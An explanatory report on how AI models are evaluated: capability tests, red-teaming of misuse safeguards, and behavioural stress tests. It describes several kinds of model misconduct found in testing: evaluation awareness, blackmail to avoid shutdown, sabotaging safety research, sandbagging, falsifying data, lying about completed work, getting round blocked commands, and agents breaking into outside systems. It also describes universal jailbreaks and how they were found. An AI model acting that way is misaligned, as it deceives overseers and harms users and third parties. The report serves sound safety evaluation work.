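Broken tasks can push a score either way. A missing file can make a task impossible, and an answer left in the wrong folder can make it trivial. Careful evaluators make such mistakes too. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on the institute's hardest simulated network. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error had given the model a head start. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 of 12 runs,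 and an infrastructure fault stopped the other, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI ran as a control, failed every time, so if it had the same head start, the error can't have made the network easy.

### Barnett and Thiergart's objection

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the danger of losing control of AI, think evaluations have limits that better harnesses and more careful scoring would not remove. They accept that evaluations establish lower bounds on ability and could in principle assess misuse of an existing model. But they argue that there are three other things that no method can do if it judges ability from observed behaviour.

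Capability evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out all of its abilities. Further training, a new harness or a new way of using the model could let it succeed at tasks it failed during testing. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might also learn the missing skills from material it reads while working.

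They also doubt that evaluators can forecast what later models will do. Developers' safety frameworks often rely on early-warning capabilities, lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. If a model lacks the early-warning ability, the developer assumes that scaling can continue for a while. This works only if the lesser ability appears first, and early enough for the next test to detect it before the dangerous one appears. One advance in training could produce both at once.

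Finally, evaluators test only for threats they have thought of. A model trained on genetic data as well as text might identify a biological danger that no biologist had considered, so nobody would have written a test for it.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that evaluations can't prove an upper bound on a model's capabilities, but they undervalue weaker evidence. If skilled testers with a generous budget and no safeguards to bypass can't get a model past the first few steps of an attack, an amateur probably can't either. A release decision often needs only that kind of claim. Whether the claim holds depends on four common replies to their argument, each of which is more convincing for human misuse than for a model acting on its own.

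#### Outdoing the likely attacker

For misuse, an evaluator only needs to find more of what a model can do than attackers will. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle. An evaluator can have a version of the model without safeguards, a large budget and help from the developer, while an attacker may have only an ordinary account. This probably gives the evaluator an advantage over amateurs. An advantage over a state is doubtful, since outsiders can't measure a state's skills, and the advantage disappears if someone steals the weights.

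Evaluators also lose their advantage over attackers when the developer publishes the model's weights. Once Moonshot releases Kimi K3's weights, attackers can use the same model as CAISI, retrain it, and keep working on it for years. Evaluators can't credibly claim that a test completed within days of the model's launch outdid what those attackers could achieve.

An evaluator of an autonomous model has to be better than the model itself at finding what it can do, because a misaligned model might use abilities that no tester had found. This worry is easier to dismiss while models depend on harnesses that people build, since testers can supply a better one than the model will have in use. But models already write software well, so they might be able to build better harnesses for themselves.

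#### Fine-tuning

Because fine-tuning can bring out suppressed abilities, it makes evaluations stronger evidence about misuse, particularly when attackers can't fine-tune the model themselves. It may also reveal what a sandbagging model can do, if people can supply examples of good performance. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply examples of an attack that humans haven't discovered. Fine-tuning is therefore least useful for measuring the superhuman abilities that would matter most in an autonomous model.

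#### Safety margins

A developer can act when a model's abilities are still well below the level it fears, but deciding how far below is difficult because it requires a forecast. Some forecasts have held up. For example, METR judged that modest further development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and spreading. When METR later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found a low-risk improvement in line with the trend.

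Forecasts of cyber capabilities have been less accurate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra later solved it in every completed run. Counting only complete solves can hide steady progress on earlier steps, so developers should base their margins on partial progress where they can. Even so, a margin based on the February trend would have been too small.

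If a developer misjudges the margin for misuse, it can still test the finished model and decide not to release it, provided nobody has already stolen it. An autonomous model might already be dangerous during training or internal use, so a test before release could come too late. The margin therefore matters more for autonomy, and existing forecasts are not good enough to show that it is wide enough.

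#### Frequent retesting

Test results go out of date even if the threat doesn't change, so retesting helps. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the later one completed a simulated network called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Versions with the same name can therefore differ in capability, which makes a new model name a poor trigger for retesting. AISI's list of triggers includes new tools, longer inputs, the option for customers to fine-tune a model, and better harnesses published by other people.

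If the developer still controls a model, retesting is a good way to deal with new methods of misuse, as long as the developer is willing to restrict the model after a bad result. Once the weights are published, testers can still warn defenders, but no one can recall the model. For an autonomous model, developers would need to test during training, often enough that a dangerous ability couldn't appear and do damage between two tests, but no schedule can guarantee this if the ability appears suddenly.

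None of the four replies addresses threats that nobody has imagined, though more open-ended tests can help. AISI sometimes gives testers a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and watches how far the model can take it. It also built Zero Energy without planting an attack route, and the Astra models found routes anyway. Evaluators can design tests that allow for unexpected results, but they still choose the setting.

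### From a score to real harm

Differences between tests and real conditions usually make the scores look too alarming. The Last Ones has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately left a way through. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, but no security team was watching. AISI also disabled the Astra models' cyber safeguards, so a customer using the public version wouldn't have had the same help. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge all of their work than when a program checks one outcome.

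Other differences favour the attacker. An attacker can choose among thousands of companies and needs only one with weak defences, so a model that would fail against a typical bank can still do a great deal of damage. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, so almost anyone could afford repeated attempts.

Tests on real software can show whether a model's dangerous skills work outside a simulation. Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, ran such tests on GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in widely used programs and mobile systems. This is strong evidence of such a skill, though finding a flaw is only one part of an attack.

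A human uplift study measures how much better people do at a harmless version of a harmful task with a model than with existing tools such as internet search. This shows the model's contribution more directly than any test score, because a model may know a great deal that a novice can't use or could have found with a search engine. AISI uses these studies to work out which level of ability should cause concern, then tracks models against that level with cheaper automated tests. The studies are slow and need careful design, so nobody can run one for every threat and every new model.

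Agents complicate the comparison because the person may no longer need to understand the model's answer. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can write and run scripts on demand. Having to install it may still deter some people without technical skills, but chatbots can help them do that. RAND also saw one model save time and money by building on a break-in that a different model had begun. A test that starts every model on a fresh network would miss this. RAND wants cyber evaluations to include active defenders, and AISI is adding them to its simulated networks.

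## Red-teaming the safeguards against misuse

Red-teamers try to get dangerous help from a model with its safeguards on, whereas evaluators measuring what the model can do often switch them off. If the red-teamers fail, what that shows depends on whom they were imitating, which version they attacked and how long they kept trying.

### Setting up the test

The client first has to decide on the attacker's skill, time, money and access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes several attackers. For biological weapons, OpenAI considers a novice trying to make a known pathogen and an expert trying to make a new one. For cyberattacks, it considers well-resourced groups, smaller operations and an intruder who takes over a trusted customer's account.

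The team's effort should match the attacker's. OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators warns that too large a budget can make a problem look likelier or more severe than it is, while too small a one can hide it. Inside access makes the two efforts harder to compare. When AISI and four private firms tested GPT-5.6 before its release in July 2026, they could read the reasoning of the program that monitors the model's answers. They could also see immediately how the filters had labelled each attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) points out that real attackers can't do this. Such access partly makes up for a short test, but it also makes the hours the team needs to get past the safeguards a poor estimate of what an ordinary customer would need.

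The testers also need to know which layers of protection are running. GPT-5.6 has trained refusals, filters that read its internal activations, a monitor that can block an answer, and a system for restricting or banning accounts. OpenAI's routine jailbreak scores come from the model alone, so they don't measure how well the finished product is protected. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI let AISI switch off selected protections and account enforcement to probe the rest. With enforcement off, a team can keep trying long after a customer would have lost the account.

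The type of account can affect what a model will do more than any other factor. On tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a software flaw is usable), Astra completed 2.4% with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. Finding no problems with standard access therefore doesn't show that the safeguards would stop an attacker who steals a defender's login.

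Finally, the parties need to agree on what counts as a success. Getting a model to answer a forbidden question is weak evidence of success, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use, as AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) cautions. A jailbreak can also make a model less competent. OpenAI checks for this by running jailbreaks on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search and 83.6% without it. Since the jailbreak left the model almost as capable, protection against it depended on how often the safeguards blocked it.

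A red team that counts only successful attacks would give a perfect score to a filter that blocks everything. So the client should also have the safeguards tested on harmless requests, especially those from biologists and security researchers, whose ordinary work can look suspicious.

Under Appendix 3.3 of the EU's Code of Practice, signatories should test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. The more a developer relies on those safeguards when it judges a risk acceptable, the more thorough the testing should be. Signatories have to consider whether a safeguard works as planned, whether people can get around it and whether it is likely to weaken. The Code leaves the choice of adversary and budget largely to the developer, so two signatories could run tests of very different difficulty and both comply.

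### Experts, automated attacks and bounties

Expert teams are good at long, inventive attacks that need judgement. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic requests. They developed it in six hours, according to The Decoder.

But a small team can follow up only a limited number of ideas. OpenAI hires many of the same private firms for each launch, so they already know its policies and the weaknesses of earlier models. This saves time, but a team that has overlooked something before may well overlook it again. A client who can afford two teams should probably choose one that hasn't tested its models before.

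Automated attacks can make far more attempts than human testers can. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* describes hundreds of thousands of attempts on the two models, covering 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Programs can also repeat every old attack after each update, which is tedious and expensive to do by hand. They are less reliable than people at judging whether an answer is dangerous, so someone has to check the apparent successes.

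Red-teaming programs used to depend heavily on attacks that people had already invented, but this is changing. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of chip time searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With the best one, the model solved 10% of the CyberGym tasks under the initial safeguards and none after OpenAI improved them.

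AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its own testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. A client worried about a capable attacker therefore has reason to pay for experts before paying for more computing.

Bounties and public challenges bring in people a developer might not think to hire. In 2025 Anthropic reported on two rounds of testing for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In the first round, a bounty, participants spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In a later public challenge, participants found one within a week. The larger number of participants may not fully explain the difference, because Anthropic had changed the classifiers between rounds to refuse fewer harmless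 requests.

SC Media reported that GPT-5 went through about 5,000 hours of internal and external red-teaming before its release in August 2025, yet at least three groups of researchers soon claimed to have jailbroken it.

The organiser of a bounty has little control over who takes part or how hard they try. If nobody claims the prize, the safeguards may be strong, or the prize may have been too small to interest the best attackers. Someone who plans to use or sell a jailbreak also has a reason to keep it secret. The organiser can make an unclaimed prize more informative by recording the participants' hours and experience.

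### The time and cost of breaking in

Red-teamers can report how much effort an attack took, which is more useful than a pass or fail. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Its experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. Finding it took 10 minutes on the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. On the later system it took over 7 hours and required a new attack, about 40 times as much effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

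That improvement didn't extend to every system or subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes breaking some companies' latest models in about 30 minutes and others' in about five hours. A model can be well defended against biological misuse and poorly defended against everything else, partly because a company can block most questions about weaponising a virus without inconveniencing many customers. Blocking questions about cybersecurity is harder because defenders and attackers ask for much the same help.

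Safeguards also do not improve automatically as models become more capable. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, those scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their defences.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks.

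GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards withstood testing weeks after AISI had repeatedly broken GPT-5.6's. In the meantime, OpenAI had worked to fix the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. AISI had also had inside access that a paying customer lacks. The two tests therefore measured different things, and neither shows that the model is unbreakable. Any estimate of the dollars or hours needed to break the safeguards applies only to a particular attacker and configuration, and it can fall sharply overnight if somebody publishes a working attack.

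### Fixing and retesting

When testers report a jailbreak, the developer reproduces it, changes the safeguards and runs the attack again. Ordinary technical problems can disrupt this last step. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times. A configuration problem in the deployed version kept AISI from verifying how well the final safeguards worked, so the public received the model without that check.

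A successful retest shows that the developer has fixed a particular vulnerability, at least in the version tested. For example, Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 reported internal and external red-teaming of the model's cyber safeguards, but a jailbreak then prompted the US government to impose export controls. By 1 July the model was available again with a new filter that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That is strong evidence that the filter works against this technique, but no evidence about other techniques. Even a success rate below 1% could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

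Retesting with only the original attack is therefore too easy a test. The developer should also try variations and, ideally, ask the person who found the vulnerability to look for another, since that person understands why the first attack worked. OpenAI addressed every jailbreak reported in GPT-5.6, but AISI still expected further red-teaming to uncover similar ones, so reporting only the fixes would have been misleading.

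A repair can also fail later, when the developer updates the model, loosens a filter that annoys customers or adds a new tool. The Code of Practice requires signatories to reassess their safety framework if they have reasonable grounds to believe it no longer works, for example because safeguards have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. It would be sensible for developers to rerun the known attacks after every update without waiting for such grounds.

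### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own framework, so the safeguards had to prevent more serious misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI had generated the test prompts with programs instructed to jailbreak its earlier models, which were therefore bound to do badly. However, half the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to recognise familiar attacks.

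Four private outside red teams looked for jailbreaks that would get around OpenAI's policies while leaving the model able to do the harmful work. They received feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, but none found a jailbreak that met the criteria.

This is better than the GPT-5.6 result but weaker than it sounds. If each team's campaign counts as one trial, four clean campaigns still allow a chance of up to about 53% that another such campaign would succeed. OpenAI also set the criteria, though it is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which would make results easier to compare. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that drew out help with developing exploits, and the company added protections against them. Those searches used the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which may have made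 the task easier, but they show that there were still jailbreaks to find.

The card's red-teaming section doesn't report a safeguard test by AISI, which had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round. A clean result from AISI would be stronger evidence for Astra's safeguards than one from a fifth private firm.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested how often the safeguards failed to refuse harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones. OpenAI reports that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still answered about one in six of these requests, though the answers may vary a lot in how dangerous they are. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the improvement came with more refusals for legitimate users.

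Later in September, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. The new models refuse more attacks by themselves, but the private teams' results for Astra may not apply to them. AISI's results for GPT-5.6 are probably at least as relevant.

### Copies without the safeguards

A red team's results for the hosted product don't apply to a downloaded or stolen copy of the model, which runs without the developer's filters, monitors and account bans. AISI reports that basic techniques also cheaply remove the model's trained refusals.

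Developers can instead try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI found this effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but not necessarily durable when someone trains the model further. A red team testing an open-weight model should therefore include people allowed to retrain it. If it doesn't, the capability evaluation with safeguards off is a better guide to the capabilities an attacker will have.

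### Whether the testing is theatre

By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and it later broke the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A sceptic could reasonably say this testing is for show, because testers find a few weaknesses, the developer fixes them and announces that the model is ready, and the next determined attacker finds another.

The usual reply is that safeguards needn't be perfect to reduce misuse, because safeguards that an expert can break may still stop most people. On this view, the rise from 10 minutes to over 7 hours of expert work is a real gain, particularly against the novices biologists worry about.

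The sceptic can rightly reply that only one person has to find a universal jailbreak. Once an expert shares it, a novice can copy it, and the 10-minute attack in AISI's comparison was quick because the weakness was already public. Making jailbreaks harder to find therefore helps much more if the developer notices a shared one and blocks it quickly. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock response programme for this purpose. Clients should ask for the typical time from report to verified repair, as well as how many hours it took to break in.

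Defenders of safeguards also point out that serious harm takes many steps, and the developer has a chance to catch the attacker at each one. GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber examples in a deliberately difficult test. If an attacker needed three such steps and the monitor's misses were independent, the chance of getting through all three unnoticed would be under 1%. But a universal jailbreak is dangerous because the misses aren't independent, since an attack that gets past the monitor once may get past it every time. Detection then depends on signs that the jailbreak doesn't hide, such as a suspicious pattern across many conversations.

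AISI argues that even if safeguards only delay misuse, they create an "adaptation buffer" between when defenders learn of a capability and when malicious users can easily get it. Software companies can use that time to fix flaws. The buffer may be short, though, because attackers don't need to jailbreak a closed model once an open-weight model can do the job. In 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

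Red-teaming does not measure how much misuse the safeguards have prevented. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but acknowledges that they also hinder harmless users. Better evidence would come from counting how many people with clearly malicious aims gave up, lost their accounts or moved to another model.

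No red-team result so far justifies calling a model safe from experts. But red-teaming is more than theatre, because its results differ between models and are not always reassuring. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and broke two of them for less than the price of a cheap laptop. It published the results with a proposed minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use, so the companies that did badly have little excuse for not adopting them.

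## Stress testing a model's behaviour

A behavioural stress test examines what a model does when nobody is asking it to cause harm, whereas a red team tests whether safeguards stop someone who wants to do harm. Testers give the model an ordinary task, make it hard or disadvantageous to complete honestly, and observe what it does. They want to know how it behaves when its goals conflict, when it seems to be unobserved, or when a good score would make it lose something, such as an ability the developer would remove.

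Evaluators call such a tendency a propensity. It is a rate that changes with the circumstances, so "the model deceives users 2% of the time" means little without a description of the tasks, the instructions and the pressure the model was under.

### Building the test

A stress-test scenario has to offer the model a tempting way to misbehave. For its GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI used some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the model has to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI also planted a second string in a nearby service that was easier to break into but wasn't part of the assignment. Repeated failure at the assigned problem put pressure on the model to attack that service. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting and without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the service in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked it,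 and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

Evaluators use a control condition, which changes one feature of the scenario, to find out what drives a behaviour. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In 20,000 control runs, Apollo added an explanation to the prompt of how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified no labels. Random slips at the original rate would have produced false labels in about 34 of the control runs, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation unless the warning made Astra more careful.

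AISI tested how changing the rules affected Astra's behaviour. It put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and checked whether it attacked outside software projects. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Clear instructions prevented most of the attacks, but customers can't be sure that the instructions they wrote are clear enough.

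Scoring needs more than one category of failure, because a single failure rate can combine failures of very different severity. In another of OpenAI's tests, a second model has blocked a command as unsafe, and the tested model fails if it tries to get round that decision. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. It exploited a gap in the blocking system in only 0.3% of runs.

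The model's written reasoning can help testers tell a lie from a mistake. For the GPT-5.6 system card, AISI placed the model in the middle of safety research that an AI had already begun to sabotage. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those runs, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but didn't mention it to the user. A tester who saw only the messages might have mistaken the sabotage for poor work.

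Evidence from a model's written reasoning is getting weaker. OpenAI found that merely telling Astra that a program monitors its reasoning can make it write down much less of that reasoning. Astra can also do more than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing anything down. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on LessWrong, cites AISI's finding that Astra gets half its answers right on mathematics tasks of up to about 30 minutes without written reasoning. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes.

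### The 2025 test of training against scheming

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo published the best-known stress test of this kind, which examined a training method as well as the models. It studied scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend. Apollo's Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, explained that scheming is hard to train away because it is deceptive. Training might remove it or teach the model to hide it better. eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research* quotes OpenAI's warning that "both outcomes look the same from the outside".

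OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports how often two models already in use, o3 and o4-mini, took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information, before and after further training. The researchers trained versions of both models with a method called deliberative alignment, which taught them to read and reason about a general set of rules against scheming before acting. Across a varied set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though rare but serious failures remained.

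OpenAI cautioned that the trained models might have improved partly because they had become better at recognising tests. In the experiments described earlier, removing o3's remarks about being tested nearly doubled its covert actions. If awareness had the same effect on the trained o3, removing it would raise the rate from 0.4% to about 0.7%, still far below the 13% seen before training.

That calculation is only mildly reassuring. Training may have changed how much the model's behaviour depends on awareness of being tested, and the researchers could remove that awareness only where o3 had written it down. OpenAI acknowledged that the results relied on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning, and considered the field "unprepared" for models that recognise tests and reason opaquely. A year later, Astra was somewhat closer to being such a model.

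### Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5

In a sandbagging test, the evaluator gives the model a reason to do badly and checks whether its score drops. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 context indicating that high scores might lead its developers to remove knowledge from it or block its release, then compared its answers with those it gave without that incentive.

According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 scored 100% on two sets of questions, both with and without the incentive, and 99.6% on a third task that rewarded it for scoring below 50%. It was the first OpenAI model that didn't sandbag on any of Apollo Research's tests of this kind. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes GPT-5 deliberately underperforming to avoid losing capabilities that it needed for a long-term goal.

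However, on the third task, 52% of the samples with the incentive showed moderate or stronger signs in the reasoning that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% without the incentive. In some of the samples with the incentive, the model identified it as a sandbagging or deception test. The suspicion evidently came from the incentive rather than the questions, and a sandbagging test requires an incentive.

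The other 48% of samples are more informative. Overall accuracy was 99.6%, so if each sample counts equally, accuracy in those samples must have been at least about 99.2%, even if they contained every wrong answer. GPT-5.5 therefore answered honestly when its reasoning showed little or no suspicion, though it may have suspected a test without writing so. Evaluators should always report results separately for samples with and without signs of awareness, so that readers don't have to work out such limits themselves.

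GPT-5.5 did less well when given an impossible programming task. It lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. A model that passes a test of strategic deception can therefore still mislead a user about whether the work is done.

Rates of test awareness are also hard to compare between reports. Apollo's published figures for GPT-5.5 include 22.1%, 27.7% and 43%, depending on the version, the tests and the reasoning setting. Apollo reported 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, against 43% for a GPT-5.5 version, and warned that the difference could mean the newer model was less aware of tests or only that it showed its awareness less. In about 70% of samples from one sandbagging test, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring. A model that guesses wrongly may change its behaviour in ways the evaluator doesn't expect.

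### Training towards the test

A developer can also spoil a behavioural test by training on cases like it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with such training at Anthropic. The tests placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the model did not take such actions.

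Training the model on examples of good behaviour cut its misbehaviour on the tests from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons cut it to about 3%, and a larger set of these cut it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call training on such cases risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

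Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had this kind of training. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations very different from the training cases it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on those cases. A customer who saw only the blackmail score would have concluded that the problem was solved.

The team got better results by training the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. This matched the best result on the tests with about a twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did best for overall misbehaviour on an older version of Anthropic's broader audit. Because the advice was so unlike the tests, the improvement is better evidence of a general change. The experiments mainly used small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out dangerous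 behaviour in scenarios they didn't test.

A client should therefore ask how closely the training resembled each test. OpenAI answers part of this question for Astra. After training finished, it built the test with the blocked command and another in which the model meets a warning or an access restriction. Astra tried to get round the restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed the test with the planted service after its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. It says it didn't build training exercises to match that test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. An outside evaluator with private scenarios can give stronger assurance.

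### Getting round evaluation awareness

Apollo's results for Astra show how much a model's awareness of being tested can weaken the evidence from a good score. In the labelling task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36% of runs and Astra in 0.17%. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo also had only three days for its tests, and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. It concluded that the low rates "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

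If Astra behaved well only in the half of runs where it voiced suspicion, and otherwise behaved like GPT-5.6 Sol, it would still have falsified data in about 18% of runs. For awareness to explain the whole difference between the models, it would have to suppress misbehaviour in more than 99% of runs. So Astra either really behaves better on this task or recognises the test nearly every time, often without writing so. The second possibility is plausible because, as the AI publication Transformer points out, Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so its true rate of awareness may be higher than the measured one.

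#### More realistic scenarios

The simplest remedy is to remove the clues. Anthropic added 70 new scenarios to Petri, its tool for automated behavioural audits, along with measures to make scenarios more realistic. AISI used a version of Petri for its tests of attacks on outside software. Even so, Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies.

AISI's tests of whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage safety research were less obvious as tests. The model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 3.2% of runs where it started afresh and 9% of those where sabotage had already begun. Realistic scenarios can evidently keep the rate low, at least for awareness that the model writes down. But each new model may notice flaws that its predecessor missed, so evaluators have to measure awareness again for each one.

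#### Replaying real work

The replay method described earlier avoids invented scenarios. OpenAI applied it to 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced the next turn, and another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. It flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one flagged turn, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

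The method has had some success. An earlier replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff used the model. For ChatGPT conversations, the simulation was typically off by a factor of 1.5.

Replays of agents' work are still imperfect copies. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real session from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. Leaving out the replays where either model showed awareness made little difference, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

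A more troubling weakness is that OpenAI judged misbehaviour by examining the model's reasoning. Astra's reasoning is shorter and contains less incriminating detail, so some of the apparent improvement may be due to misbehaviour going undetected. Replaying only the next turn would also miss a plan that unfolds over several turns, and a model doing ordinary office work rarely has the chance to do something catastrophic.

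#### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also check a model's internal activations for signs that it is aware of being tested. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found unwritten signs of this awareness in 6.5% of cases for Mythos Preview and written signs in 0.8%. In later work, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into text and found such signs 16% of the time, even though the model never mentioned a test.

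Evidence from a model's internals can also help explain a bad result. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic says the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Analysis of the model's internals indicated that it was aware at the time that it was crossing a line, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation.

The most direct remedy is to suppress the model's internal signs of awareness that it is being tested, then repeat the test. When Anthropic did this to Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, misbehaviour rose, which suggests that ordinary tests had made those models look slightly better behaved than they were. The size of the effect is hard to interpret, because suppressing awareness may disturb other things as well, and the altered model isn't the one customers use. The tools may also miss forms of awareness that researchers haven't learned to recognise.

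### Whether contrived scenarios exaggerate the danger

Many of these tests use contrived, melodramatic scenarios. For example, a company plans to replace its AI, and an inbox contains evidence that the engineer in charge is having an affair. One can fairly object that a model's behaviour in such a scenario is weak evidence of what it will do in a real office.

Some evidence supports the objection. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs in fiction. In one of the tests, misbehaviour was considerably more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Apollo found that strongly worded goals in the system prompt significantly affected how much GPT-5 deceived people. The rates from such tests are not forecasts. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted service in over half of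 the runs, but the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in only 0.135% of its replayed tasks.

Stress tests are meant to find the conditions under which a model misbehaves, and some of those conditions have since occurred outside tests. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. AISI based its scenario about outside software on real attacks by models.

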